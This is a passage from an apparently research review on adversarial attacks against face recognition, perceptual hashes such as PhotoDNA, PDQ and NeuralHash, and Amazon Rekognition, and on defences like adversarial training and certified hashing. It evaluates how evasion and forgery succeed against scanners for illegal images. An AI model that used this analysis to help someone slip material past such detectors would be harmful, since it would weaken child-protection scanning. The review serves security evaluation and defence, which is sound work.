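A separate problem was that ten of the thirteen methods used the same four thresholds, one for each recognition network, and none of the papers explained where they came from. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced them to code from July 2021 for a method called Adv-Makeup. That code labelled them as thresholds for a 1% false-match rate.

The researchers calculated new thresholds from 500 unperturbed photographs and measured how many unrelated pairs the copied ones accepted.

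| Network | Copied threshold | Calibrated, whole image | Calibrated, aligned crop | False matches at copied threshold, whole image | False matches at copied threshold, aligned crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.202 | 0.179 | 2.32% | 1.41% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.311 | 0.271 | 3.67% | 1.82% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.483 | 0.467 | 2.38% | 2.04% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.402 | 0.288 | 5.36% | 0.79% |

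Whole photographs of different people can share backgrounds and framing, which makes their descriptors more similar, so they need a higher threshold. The copied thresholds fit aligned crops fairly well, but most of the papers applied them to whole images or bounding boxes.

This collection doesn't identify the people in it, so the researchers had assumed that every pair showed two different people. They repeated the calculation with 500 labelled people from another collection, using one photograph of each. The copied thresholds accepted 1.5% to 8.9% of pairs of different people on whole images, compared with 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned crops.

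Suppose four attacked photographs score 0.25, 0.33, 0.37 and 0.45 against MobileFace on whole images. Three of them succeed as dodging attempts at the calibrated threshold of 0.402, but only one does at the copied threshold of 0.302. If they are impersonation attempts instead, one succeeds at the calibrated threshold and three at the copied one. The lower, copied threshold therefore understates how often dodging succeeds and overstates how often impersonation does.

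Calibrated thresholds also reduced success on whole images in the researchers' reruns of two impersonation methods, from 30.2% to 14.1% for AMT-GAN and from 31.6% to 14.7% for DiffAM. The published rates may not halve in the same way. DiffAM's paper reports 75.79%, and the researchers could explain only part of the gap between that and their 31.6%.

Correcting the thresholds also changed how much alignment appeared to reduce the attacks' success. For dodging, the standard attack's loss rose from 19.3 to 30.5 points because the copied thresholds had hidden some of its success on whole images. For impersonation, AMT-GAN's apparent loss shrank from 12.8 points to 1.3, and the remaining loss could be chance, while DiffAM's loss of 5.7 points became a gain of 8.1. The evidence that whole-image tests exaggerate success through resampling therefore applies to dodging. For impersonation, the researchers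 found a threshold problem, and they tested only two methods.

### Measuring the gap without a threshold

A success rate can stay the same even when the scores change. Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and moving to the aligned pipeline raises every attacked photograph's similarity to its original by 0.04. If all the photographs score about 0.80 on whole images, the dodging success rate is 0% in both pipelines, and if they all score about 0.10, it is 100% in both. The rate changes only if some photographs score between 0.36 and 0.40 on whole images, and it may then fall sharply. A success rate near 0% or 100% is saturated, meaning that changes in the scores barely affect it.

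Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore also report how far the score itself moves. Let c_W be the cosine similarity between a perturbed photograph and its original when the software resizes both whole, and c_A the similarity when it aligns and crops both. Let τ_W and τ_A be the thresholds for the two pipelines. A dodge succeeds by the margin

m_W = τ_W − c_W on whole images, and m_A = τ_A − c_A on aligned crops.

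The change in the margin between the pipelines is

m_A − m_W = (τ_A − τ_W) − (c_A − c_W).

An unperturbed photograph is identical to its original, so both of its similarities equal 1 and its margin changes by τ_A − τ_W. That part has nothing to do with the attack. Subtracting it leaves the paired cosine shift:

Δcos = c_W − c_A

The thresholds cancel out. A negative shift means that the perturbed photograph stays more similar to its original in the aligned pipeline than in the whole-image test, so the whole-image test overstates the attack's strength.

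The researchers compared the two measures by running the standard attack on 300 photographs at six budgets.

| Budget, grey levels | Success, whole image | Change in success after alignment, points | Paired cosine shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | −2.7 | −0.030 |
| 12 | 25.2% | −11.0 | −0.037 |
| 16 | 59.6% | −22.2 | −0.037 |
| 21 | 84.5% | −20.1 | −0.034 |
| 26 | 93.2% | −10.7 | −0.032 |
| 32 | 96.3% | −5.2 | −0.028 |

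The change in success rate varied 8.2-fold over these budgets, while the cosine shift varied only 1.34-fold. If we looked only at success rates, the pipeline would seem to matter a lot for attacks of medium strength but little for very weak or very strong ones.

The shift is stable across budgets but varies between photo sets and networks. At 16 grey levels it was −0.037 here but about −0.1 in the main set of 1,000 photographs, probably because of the faulty preprocessing used to generate that set. The budget-allocating attack's shift was strongly positive on MobileFace but usually negative on the other three networks.

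Averaged over all four networks, the budget-allocating attack's shift was −0.013 when the landmarks came from the clean photograph and +0.006 when they came from the perturbed one. Both are close to zero. The paper claims that the defect was 10.7 times as large for this attack on newer networks, but that ratio means little because its denominator is the −0.013.

Users also can't work out from a cosine shift how often a system will recognise them, because that depends on the threshold and on who else is in the database. The formula works only when each photograph is compared with its own original. Two different photographs of a person start with a similarity below 1, and that similarity can differ between pipelines before any attack, so comparisons with other photographs would need a further correction.

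### A threshold chosen on validation data

In a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Mahmoudifar ran a smaller experiment with an existing network. He chose the threshold that balanced false and missed matches on 3,747 pairs of photographs kept out of the tests, and used that value, 0.227, throughout. On 3,789 new pairs, the matcher was right 91.7% of the time and wrongly accepted 8.3% of the pairs of different people.

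He then attacked 400 pairs of photographs that the matcher had judged correctly, 200 showing the same person and 200 showing different people. Each attack used knowledge of the network and altered one photograph in the pair. The table compares the one-step and many-step gradient methods.

| Budget, grey levels | One step: same person rejected | One step: different people accepted | Many steps: same person rejected | Many steps: different people accepted |
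|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 6.5% | 10.5% | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.51 | 14.5% | 29.0% | 16.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.77 | 22.5% | 43.5% | 27.5% | 55.5% |
| 1.02 | 31.5% | 62.5% | 39.0% | 72.0% |
| 1.28 | 39.5% | 72.0% | 49.5% | 82.5% |

These budgets are far below the 16 grey levels of the standard transfer attack, mainly because this attacker had access to the target network itself. The attack was also easier because it changed the aligned crop directly, so the perturbation did not have to survive detection, alignment or saving as an image file. Rounding during saving would have erased the smallest changes.

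The threshold may explain why impersonation succeeded more often than dodging. Before the attack, the average similarity was 0.607 for pairs of the same person and −0.009 for pairs of different people. On average, a dodger had to lower the score by 0.38, while an impersonator had to raise it by only 0.24. At a threshold above about 0.30, the dodger would need the smaller change. A system that guards accounts would need a higher threshold because it would normally accept far fewer than 8.3% of impostors, so the thesis doesn't show that impersonation is generally easier.

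The test photographs came from VGGFace2, the collection the network's developers had used to train it. Mahmoudifar kept the people in his validation and test sets separate, but some of them may also have been in the network's training data. The network could be less accurate on people it wasn't trained on.

He also tried four simple ways of cleaning the images before computing their descriptors. At the largest budget, the many-step attack left 34.0% of decisions correct. JPEG compression at quality 50 raised this to 59.3%, slight blurring to 55.5%, and reducing each colour channel to 16 levels to 51.8%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours, raised it to 50.8%. All four kept accuracy on unattacked pairs at 99% or higher. But the attacker hadn't planned for any of these steps and could have included them in the calculation.

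In the tests by Parlayıcı and colleagues, compression also weakened the standard attack much more than the budget-allocating attack. Lowering JPEG quality from 100 to 50 reduced the standard attack's success rate on whole images from 55.9% to 35.5%, but the budget-allocating attack's only from 93.2% to 92.9%. Compression discards fine detail first, and most of the budget-allocating attack's perturbation is coarse.

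### A visible patch is a different kind of attack

In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026) trained a network to generate a patch that an attacker pastes onto a picture. The attacker can completely replace the pixels inside the patch, but the rest of the picture stays the same. People can see the patch, so its success doesn't show that a small perturbation would work.

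Their most striking result concerns pedestrians. The system ranked images from other cameras by how likely they were to show the same person. The patch reduced mean average precision, which is high when the correct images come first, from 90% to 0.4% on the network used to train the patch generator, and from 72% to 0.4% on a different network. Random patches of the same kind reduced it only to 75% and 68%, so covering part of the person explains little of the effect.

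Making the patch look natural weakened it. Precision fell to 5% on the network used for training but only to 43% on the other. Shrinking the patch to a third of its original size also weakened it, and precision was then about 60%.

Claudel and colleagues tested impersonation with patches and report success rates of 27% against FaceNet and 54% against a ResNet-50 network. They counted a success when the similarity to the target person exceeded a preset threshold, but they don't explain how they chose it or give its false-match rate. Without a patch, the average similarity to a randomly chosen person was 0.20 under FaceNet and 0.68 under ResNet-50. The networks would need very different thresholds to be equally strict, so the two success rates don't show which network is easier to fool.

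The missing threshold also makes the comparison with earlier patches hard to interpret. The paper reports an impersonation rate of 9.1% for printed eyeglass frames and 26.7% for its own patch, but its review of earlier work says the frames' inventors reached 75%.

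## Evidence from deployed services

Companies that run image matchers often don't publish the descriptor or the threshold, whereas researchers testing a matcher in a laboratory know the first and choose the second. Meta publishes PDQ, but Microsoft has never released the algorithm behind PhotoDNA, and Apple kept the details of NeuralHash to itself. Leaked code and software extracted from phones have given researchers working copies of PhotoDNA and NeuralHash. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used such copies in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026).

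Outsiders can therefore test these descriptors, but they usually don't know what threshold a service uses, which images are in its database or what happens after a match, so most evidence about deployed systems concerns only the hash.

### PhotoDNA under ordinary processing

PhotoDNA describes an image with a list of 144 numbers between 0 and 255. Software usually compares two lists by their Euclidean distance, which is smaller for more similar images, and reports a match if the distance is within a threshold. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, knew of no official threshold, so he measured the results at many different thresholds.

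One of his test sets contained 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, which makes false matches more likely. With a distance limit of 150, PhotoDNA matched 98.8% of copies saved at JPEG quality 80 and 98.7% of those saved at quality 30, which degrades a picture much more. It also matched about 98.7% of resized copies. It matched no two different photographs at that limit, and the first false matches appeared at 225. PhotoDNA coped much less well with cropping, and raising the limit enough to match more cropped copies would have produced many false matches.

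Steinebach suggests a limit between 150 and 175 as a compromise, but expects that a service checking billions of images against a larger database may need a stricter one. He is also cautious about a claim, attributed to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), that PhotoDNA has a false-match rate below one in a trillion. His larger collection had 160,000 images, and comparing every possible pair, about 12.8 billion, would still have given far too few comparisons to measure such a rate.

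His study deliberately excludes attacks. It shows that PhotoDNA copes well with errors that a file format introduces, but an attacker chooses different errors.

### Two studies of evasion with opposite conclusions

Interest in attacks on these hashes grew with proposals for client-side scanning, in which a phone compares pictures with a database of illegal images before a messaging app encrypts them. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021, published at USENIX Security in 2022), Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye report evading five perceptual hashes for more than 99.9% of images without using the hashes' internal details. They concluded that client-side scanning systems were not ready for deployment.

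In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues found that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash were significantly robust to black-box attacks. They argued that earlier studies had given the attacker unrealistic freedom.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because PDQ is the only hash that both tested. Their PDQ tests compare as follows.

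| | Jain and colleagues | Madden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images attacked | 1,000 in each of ten runs | 100 |
| Bits that had to differ, out of 256 | More than 70, 85 or 90 | About 77 (30%) |
| Queries allowed per image | Up to about 8 million | Up to 5,000 |
| Limit on the change to the image | None for the main result | Typical change below about 25 grey levels |
| PDQ evaded | 100% | At most 1% |

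The thresholds can't explain the gap, since 77 bits falls between the values that Jain and colleagues used. The limit on image quality explains only part of it. Even at the loosest threshold, which required changing more than 90 bits, Jain and colleagues evaded PDQ for 73.4% of images while staying within the limit that Madden and colleagues later set.

That leaves the number of queries as the most likely explanation. Most images in the earlier study needed hundreds of thousands of queries, a few per cent of the 8 million. The two teams also used different attack methods, so a clean test would require running one method on the same images with several query limits.

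Whether 5,000 queries is a realistic limit depends on where the hash runs. An online service can count queries and block accounts. If the hash runs on the attacker's own phone, the operator may never see the queries. Madden and colleagues also say that slow software restricted how many queries they could make, so their limit partly reflects the practical constraints of the experiment.

Neither study settles whether people would notice the changes. A typical error of 25 grey levels corresponds to a PSNR of about 20 dB, a much larger change than most in the laboratory attacks on copy detectors. Jain and colleagues call changes of this size imperceptible, but they relied on numerical measures and their own example images. They also acknowledge that PDQ seemed to need the most visible changes.

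### How different a hash has to be

Madden and colleagues required 30% of the bits to differ because most pairs of unrelated images differ by more than that. An evader, however, only has to exceed the service's tolerance. Madden and colleagues' results vary greatly with the percentage required. The table gives the highest evasion rate that any of their attacks achieved.

| Share of bits that had to differ | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
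|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 100% | 10% | 77% |
| 30% | 92% | 1% | 28% |
| 40% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Evasion of PhotoDNA succeeded for 92% of images even under their preferred 30% requirement, so the data don't support calling all three hashes robust. The 30% requirement is probably far too strict for NeuralHash. Apple's system needed the hashes to match exactly, according to Educated Guesswork's 2021 blog post *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, so a change in any one of the 96 bits would prevent a match.

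Madden and colleagues compared PhotoDNA hashes by counting differing bits, whereas software usually uses the Euclidean distance between the hashes' numbers. In binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so a change of one can flip all eight bits. Changing 0 to 128 flips only one bit but changes the number by much more. A 30% difference in bits therefore doesn't correspond to any particular distance limit, and the 92% can't be read as the evasion rate of a deployed service.

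According to the paper, random variation accounts for part of the hashes' resistance to attack. A hash always gives the same output for the same file, but very small changes to the image can flip bits in ways that are hard to predict, so an attacker who estimates the gradient from queries gets a noisy estimate. This noise slows the attacker down, but more queries can average it out, which fits the strong effect of the query limit.

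Madden and colleagues suggest adding noise by flipping some hash bits at random. At the 30% requirement, this reduced the highest evasion rate for PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%, but at the 20% requirement the rate was still 99%. The results were almost the same whether they flipped 10, 20 or 30% of the bits, which is odd if the noise itself stopped the attack. They don't report how many ordinary copies the noisier hashes would miss.

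The forgery attempts failed for all three hashes when 90% of the bits had to match the target's. That result applies to attackers who can make few queries and don't know the algorithm, and by 2026 researchers no longer had to work without that knowledge.

### PhotoDNA after its reconstruction

In March 2026, researchers at Ghent University and KU Leuven published a mathematical description of a function that gave the same outputs as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) uses this description to evade detection and forge matches on an ordinary laptop, with reported success rates at or near 100%. The paper concludes that PhotoDNA is unreliable for detecting illicit content.

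The paper is a preprint, so its claims may change in peer review. If they hold, the robustness that Madden and colleagues measured depended heavily on PhotoDNA's algorithm staying secret. The preprint doesn't contradict Steinebach either, because he didn't test any attacks.

CyberInsider, a security news site, reports that Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version of PhotoDNA now in use. The article doesn't quote the company, and web searches turned up no statement from Microsoft. In their separate USENIX paper, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that their PhotoDNA results are accurate for the deployed version and that they are discussing the shortcomings with Microsoft.

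That second paper studied false matches between unaltered images. A 96-bit hash with evenly spread outputs should produce its first collision after about 2⁴⁸ images, or 281 trillion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found several NeuralHash collisions after hashing about 65,500 photographs of faces. These form roughly 2.1 billion pairs, so exact matches between different faces are rare per pair but common enough to matter in a large service. Apple told the researchers it had reproduced all their results and was looking into solutions.

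For PhotoDNA, pairs of different images with very similar hashes began to appear after about 25,000 to 131,000 images, depending on the distance limit. That is one such pair in roughly 0.3 to 8.6 billion pairs compared. The European Commission has cited a false-positive rate of no more than one in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this figure to a 2019 report by PhotoDNA's co-developer Hany Farid, and they say he doesn't explain in the report how he arrived at it.

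The two figures may not measure the same thing. The official figure could be for a single comparison or for one image checked against a whole database, and a service might use a stricter distance limit than those in the study. The first near-match in a collection also gives only a rough estimate of the rate. But the official estimate is hard to defend without a published method, particularly for collections of similar pictures.

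### A strict threshold that still returns scores

Amazon Rekognition is a commercial service that compares faces and returns a confidence score from 0 to 100. Its default threshold is 80, and Amazon recommends at least 99 for law enforcement. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) impersonated 92.8% of the enrolled faces in their main test at the threshold of 99.

The test of Amazon's Rekognition used reconstructed faces, some of which looked unlike the enrolled person to a human viewer. These were not ordinary photographs with minimal perturbations, so the result doesn't show how small a pixel change would fool Rekognition. The test also used Amazon's programming interface directly, so it did not cover a bank's or an airport's complete identity check, where a camera may test whether a real person is present.

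Raising the threshold did help against a weaker attack. When Kim and colleagues repeated an earlier method, its success rate on the same collection fell from 21.1% at a threshold of 80 to 0.3% at 99. But the service returns the same score whatever threshold the customer has chosen, and that score shows how close the submitted face came to the enrolled one. A stricter threshold alone is therefore insufficient when the service returns exact scores.

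One defence is for an application built on Rekognition to hide the score and tell its users only whether the face matched. Kim and colleagues warn that this may not be a complete solution, because developers and other insiders can still see the raw responses. They also found that some changes to the recognition model weakened their attack.

Rounded scores and yes-or-no answers still give an attacker some feedback. Young and colleagues have the same concern about watermark detectors, and they recommend further safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a company opens a detector to the public. Otherwise an attacker can use the detector's answers to learn how to defeat it, which security researchers call an oracle attack.

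### Limiting and watching queries

A query limit protects a service only if the attacker needs more queries than the limit allows. The 5,000 queries per image in the 2024 hash study were too few to evade PDQ at the 30% requirement, but the Rekognition attack needed at most 100 scores for each person. A limit low enough to stop the Rekognition attack could also affect legitimate customers who often check the same person.

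Operators can also look for suspicious patterns of queries. Many black-box attacks submit a long series of related images and choose each one according to the previous answer. Kim and colleagues cite studies showing that providers can detect the traces of such a series and then filter or reject the queries. An attacker who chooses all the queries in advance doesn't leave this pattern. Their paper mentions this defence only in its review of earlier work and doesn't test how often a detector would wrongly block ordinary users.

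Combining secrecy with query limits doesn't always prevent evasion either. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) describes work by Hao and colleagues, who evaded perceptual hashing on servers without access to the scanner and with only a limited number of queries. The paper also states that attacks on one perceptual hash are likely to work on many others. That seems too general, because perturbations computed on learned descriptors never evaded PDQ in the October 2026 benchmark. Attacks may transfer much more easily between hashes with similar designs.

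### Apple's safeguards of 2021

Under Apple's plan for scanning pictures uploaded to iCloud Photos, an iPhone would compute a NeuralHash of each picture and compare it, under encryption, with hashes of known illegal images. Apple would be able to decrypt the matching pictures only after an account had reached a set number of matches. The company estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. It withdrew the plan after strong criticism, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash remains on Apple devices for an undisclosed purpose.

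Requiring a minimum number of matches reduces the risk from isolated errors, but it can also let someone evade detection. Jain and colleagues modelled two groups of users who each shared 1,000 images. Each user in the first group shared 100 illegal images altered to avoid detection, while users in the second shared only legal images. The two groups were about equally likely to reach any given number of matches, because the altered images matched roughly as rarely as the legal ones.

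Educated Guesswork describes three further safeguards, all aimed at forged or accidental matches.

Apple kept the database of hashes secret so that a forger would not know which values to aim for, but anybody with a registered image and a copy of NeuralHash could compute that image's hash. Database secrecy also did nothing to prevent evasion, since an evader already has the image and only needs to change its hash enough to avoid a match. Keeping the algorithm secret too would have made both attacks harder, but it would have conflicted with Apple's claims that outsiders could verify the system.

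Apple would then check each match with a second perceptual hash, which it also kept secret. This works well only if the two hashes make their mistakes independently. If the first hash falsely matches one in a million pairs and the second falsely matches one in a thousand, independent errors would coincide in one in a billion. If the second hash makes all the same mistakes as the first, the rate stays at one in a million.

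Two hashes can look different and still fail on the same images. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a second hash that applies a cryptographic hash to NeuralHash's output. Its values would look unrelated to NeuralHash's, but any two images with the same NeuralHash would also share the second value. The post calls on Apple to publish statistics on how often its two hashes agree by mistake, which it could do without revealing the second algorithm.

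Requiring a second hash to match before anyone reviews a picture can also make evasion easier, because an evader has to defeat only one of the two. A service could instead accept a match from either hash, which would make evasion harder but produce many of the false matches of both. The better rule depends on whether wrongly flagged images or missed ones cause more harm.

The last safeguard was human review. A forged match is normally an innocent picture, so a reviewer should be able to reject it before anyone reports the user to the police. Reviewers can't catch images that evade detection, because they see only the images that the system has flagged.

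A loose threshold also creates more work for reviewers. Jain and colleagues estimated how many innocent images a PDQ scanner with a database of 100,000 images would flag each day among 4.5 billion pictures shared on WhatsApp. They estimated about 1 million at a threshold of 70 differing bits and 1.6 billion at a threshold of 90. Reviewing 1 million images a day at ten seconds each would take about 350 people working eight-hour shifts. In an encrypted messaging service, each review would also expose a private picture to a stranger.

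The estimate comes from a general image collection and would be lower with a tighter threshold, but it shows why an operator can't simply loosen the threshold until the system catches altered images. Adding altered copies to the database isn't an easy solution either, because Jain and colleagues found that repeated attacks on one image produced widely different hashes.

Apple's scan seems to have had little protection against evasion. Educated Guesswork argues that Apple designed it assuming that no one would seriously try to evade it, since it covered only pictures that people chose to upload to iCloud.

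### How often people evade deployed matchers

None of these studies measures how often users of a real service try to evade a matcher, or how often they succeed. The number of images a service misses depends on both. If 90% of altered copies got through, a service would miss 900 in every 10 million uploads when one upload in 10,000 was an altered copy, but only nine when one in a million was.

A service's match counts can't be used to work out how many evasions succeed, because a successful evasion is recorded as an ordinary unmatched image. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel mention that NCMEC has reported a sharp increase in detections in recent years, but the increase could reflect more sharing, more scanning or better reporting.

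Where the law and the service's privacy rules allow it, an operator could get a partial estimate of how many attacks evaded its matcher by running a different matcher on a random sample of past uploads and reviewing the new matches. The operator would still have to separate deliberate attacks from copies that the first matcher missed after ordinary cropping or editing, and would not find images that evaded both matchers.

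## Defences tested by experiment and by proof

Operators can also change the matcher itself so that evading it takes a larger perturbation, no matter how many queries the attacker makes. Some researchers test these defences by running known attacks against them and counting how many succeed. Others prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change the matcher's decision.

A perturbation may fail against a defended matcher simply because the attacker computed it for an undefended one, so such a failure is weak evidence that the defence works. Security researchers therefore want adaptive evaluations, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it.

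### Cleaning the image before comparing it

The easiest defence is to compress, blur or denoise every image before computing its descriptor, to try to remove the perturbation. This helps against an attacker who doesn't expect it, as JPEG compression did in Mahmoudifar's face experiment.

Cleaning the image makes the problem only slightly harder for an attacker who expects it. If c is the cleaning step, the matcher computes f(c(x)) instead of f(x), which is another descriptor with its own gradient. Suppose a blur removes half of the squared length of the score's gradient. The gradient is then √0.5, or about 0.71, times as long as before, so by the first-order estimate the attacker needs a perturbation about 1.4 times as long. In the theory section's worked example, the distance to the threshold would grow from 0.3 to 0.42, still much less than one grey level per pixel value. To make that distance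 ten times as long, the blur would have to remove 99% of the gradient's squared length, and it would probably also remove much of the detail that distinguishes one picture from another.

Compression is harder for the attacker to deal with because it rounds numbers, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. As with the toy hash, the attacker can ignore the rounding and use the gradient of the smooth calculation behind it. If the service chooses the cleaning step at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random choices.

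There is little published evidence on how well cleaning works when attackers of image matchers know about it. In *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested DISCO, an existing method for cleaning attacked images, and found it extremely vulnerable to ordinary projected gradient descent. They call its published robustness "heavily overstated" but give no figures. The face experiments by Parlayıcı and colleagues are better evidence, although alignment isn't meant as a defence. Alignment greatly weakened their standard attack, but not once the attacker included alignment in the calculation.

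Cleaning may still stop perturbations computed for a different matcher. But it also changes the scores of unrelated pairs, so the operator has to set the threshold again.

### Training a hash on attacked images

In adversarial training, the software searches for a perturbation of each training image that changes the descriptor as much as possible, then adjusts the network so that the perturbation changes the descriptor less.

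Singhi and colleagues used this method for DINOHash, a 96-bit perceptual hash. DINOv2 turns the image into 768 numbers, a fixed calculation reduces these to 96 uncorrelated ones, and the hash records whether each is positive or negative. The researchers first trained the network to give an attacked image the same hash as the clean one, but it learned to give every image the same hash. No perturbation can change such a hash, but every pair of images would match.

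They then used a frozen copy of the original network to set the target. With H for the hash in training, H₀ for the frozen one and d for the number of differing bits, the new goal was to

minimise the sum, over the training images x, of max d(H(x + δ), H₀(x))

where the maximum is over perturbations δ of at most 8 grey levels. A constant hash does badly on this measure because H₀ gives different images different hashes. Since bits have no useful gradient, the software worked with the 96 numbers behind them. The researchers also added a term that keeps the hashes of unattacked images close to the original ones.

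They believed they were the first to train a perceptual hash adversarially, but *ARIA* (2022) had already trained image fingerprints this way. Under attack, its model found 85.1% of manipulated images, compared with 0.0% for earlier work. Without an attack, it found 91.6%, compared with 80.1%. *ARIA* reports that training took about twice as long as usual. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) also reports that adversarial training improved both the accuracy and the robustness of a similarity measure. Making a model more robust therefore doesn't always reduce its accuracy on ordinary images.

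The results for DINOHash are less convincing. Singhi and colleagues attacked it with full knowledge of the network and report a "performance" of 62.0% at 4 grey levels and 64.8% at 8. NeuralHash and a watermark called Stable Signature scored 0.1% or less. The paper doesn't define this measure, but its other tests report the share of bits that stay the same. If these figures measure that too, an attacked image keeps about 60 of its 96 bits. Two unrelated images agree on 48 bits on average, and by the paper's formula about one unrelated pair in 100 agrees on 60 or more. A threshold low enough to catch the typical attacked copy would then produce too many false matches to be useful in a large registry.

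DINOHash's slightly better result under the larger budget is also odd. An attacker who may change each value by up to 8 levels can use every perturbation available to one limited to 4, so the search at 8 levels probably missed stronger attacks.

Sun and colleagues later included DINOHash in their tests, with a matcher that accepted pairs differing in at most 20% of their bits. Their white-box attack evaded it every time. Even their smallest budget allowed larger changes than DINOHash had trained on, but the result is consistent with the earlier figures. If 38% of the bits change at 4 grey levels, the typical attacked image is already far outside a 20% tolerance. The results therefore appear to contradict Singhi and colleagues' claim that adversarial training alone makes attacks extremely difficult, even for someone with the network's parameters. The workshop paper *DINOHash* explains that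 the developers released the model openly, so anyone can get those parameters.

Singhi and colleagues calculated the false-match rate instead of measuring it. Their formula assumes that the 96 bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, which gives about one false match in a billion pairs at a 20% tolerance. But uncorrelated bits are not necessarily independent, and similar pictures may have many bits in common. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found collisions in NeuralHash, which also has 96 bits, far sooner than that assumption would predict. Sun and colleagues found no false matches when they tested DINOHash on 2,000 unrelated pairs, but that sample is too small to confirm a rate of one in a billion.

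Singhi and colleagues also say that their encrypted registry makes forgery impossible because a forger can't see the stored hashes. As with Apple's secret database, hiding the hashes doesn't stop a forger who has the registered picture and a copy of the model.

### Training with proven bounds

Adversarial training protects only against perturbations like those used in training. In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead calculate a limit on the damage that any perturbation within the budget could do, and train the network to reduce that limit. Their networks learn to imitate an existing hash, such as PDQ or PhotoDNA.

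To calculate the limit, the software tracks ranges of values through the network. If one pixel value can be anywhere from 9 to 11 and another from 4 to 6, their difference is between 3 and 7. Repeating this for every operation gives a range for each number in the hash. If the hash farthest from the original within those ranges still matches it, no perturbation within the budget can prevent a match.

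These ranges are often wider than necessary. Suppose two parts of a network compute the same value, somewhere between −1 and 1, and the next part subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the range calculation gives −2 to 2. Over many layers the excess can grow until the proof fails, even if no attack on the network would succeed. Yang and colleagues therefore also penalise loose ranges while they gradually increase the training budget. Another penalty applies when the ranges allow the hashes of two different pictures to come too close.

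Yang and colleagues used 10,000 everyday photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, to test a network that imitated PhotoDNA. They proved that, for every photograph, no perturbation of up to 8 grey levels could evade the network. For an adversarially trained network, the same proof succeeded for only 0.01% of the photographs.

A failed proof doesn't mean that an attack will succeed. Attacks with slightly larger changes, of about 9 grey levels, evaded a network trained without any defence for 89.2% of the photographs, the adversarially trained network for 68.8%, and CertPHash for 1.0%. This is good evidence that training on proven limits works better against evasion than training on attacks.

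A proof that covers changes of up to 8 grey levels is a strong result, since 2 levels were enough to defeat every learned descriptor in the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues. The proof should also largely hold for full-size uploads. If the software shrinks a picture by averaging neighbouring pixels, changing each original value by at most 8 levels can't change any value in the small version by more than 8, apart from rounding.

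The guarantee against forgery is much narrower. Yang and colleagues could calculate it only for handwritten digits and a small four-layer network, and only for collisions between images in the test set. They ruled out collisions for 95.4% of the digits. For photographs, they instead tested the defences with attacks that made changes of roughly 25 grey levels. The attacks forged a match for 18.7% of the photographs with CertPHash, 21.7% with adversarial training and 89.8% with neither, so proven limits brought little benefit beyond adversarial training.

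Training took about five times as long as for an undefended network, but slightly less time than adversarial training. Computing a hash with the finished network takes no longer than usual.

### The cost of CertPHash in false matches

Yang and colleagues report that CertPHash matched ordinary edited copies better than the hashes it imitates. Its average score was 0.98, against 0.92 for PDQ and 0.93 for PhotoDNA. The score is the chance that a true copy's hash is closer to the original's than an unrelated picture's hash is. It averages over all possible thresholds, so it doesn't show how many copies CertPHash would find at the strict threshold a large registry needs.

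In later tests, Sun and colleagues used the same 20% tolerance for every hash. The CertPHash version of PhotoDNA accepted 5.9% of unrelated pairs as matches, and the version of PDQ accepted all of them. A stricter threshold might suit these hashes better, but Yang and colleagues used an even looser one for PDQ, allowing 90 of 256 bits (about 35%) to differ.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues offer an explanation in *RD-PHash*, where they measured the entropy of each bit. A bit's entropy is 1 if it is set in exactly half of all images, and 0 if it has the same value in every image. Ordinary PDQ averaged 1.00, but the CertPHash versions averaged 0.50 and 0.43. A bit with an entropy of 0.50 has the same value in about 89% of images. If all the bits were like that, two unrelated images would differ in only about 20% of them, which is about the tolerance used in the test. The network seems to have gone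 part of the way towards the collapse in the first attempt at DINOHash, where every image got the same hash.

Jiang and colleagues propose a competing defence, RD-PHash, which modifies hashes such as PDQ without any training. In the toy hash from the theory section, an evader flips the bits whose numbers are closest to the cut-off. RD-PHash first mixes the numbers with a fixed random rotation, which spreads the size of the few large numbers across the rest and leaves fewer bits close to the cut-off. At the same budget, attackers flipped up to 71% fewer bits, and the entropy stayed at 0.97 or above. Three of these researchers also worked on the tests by Sun and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

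The tests covered only evasion. A forger often has to flip bits that are far from the cut-off, and evening out the distances could make some of those bits easier to flip.

### Hardening the reference and taking a vote

Sun and colleagues' defence, DualShield, leaves the network unchanged. They added it to eight existing perceptual hashes, including SSCD, NeuralHash, DINOHash and the two CertPHash versions.

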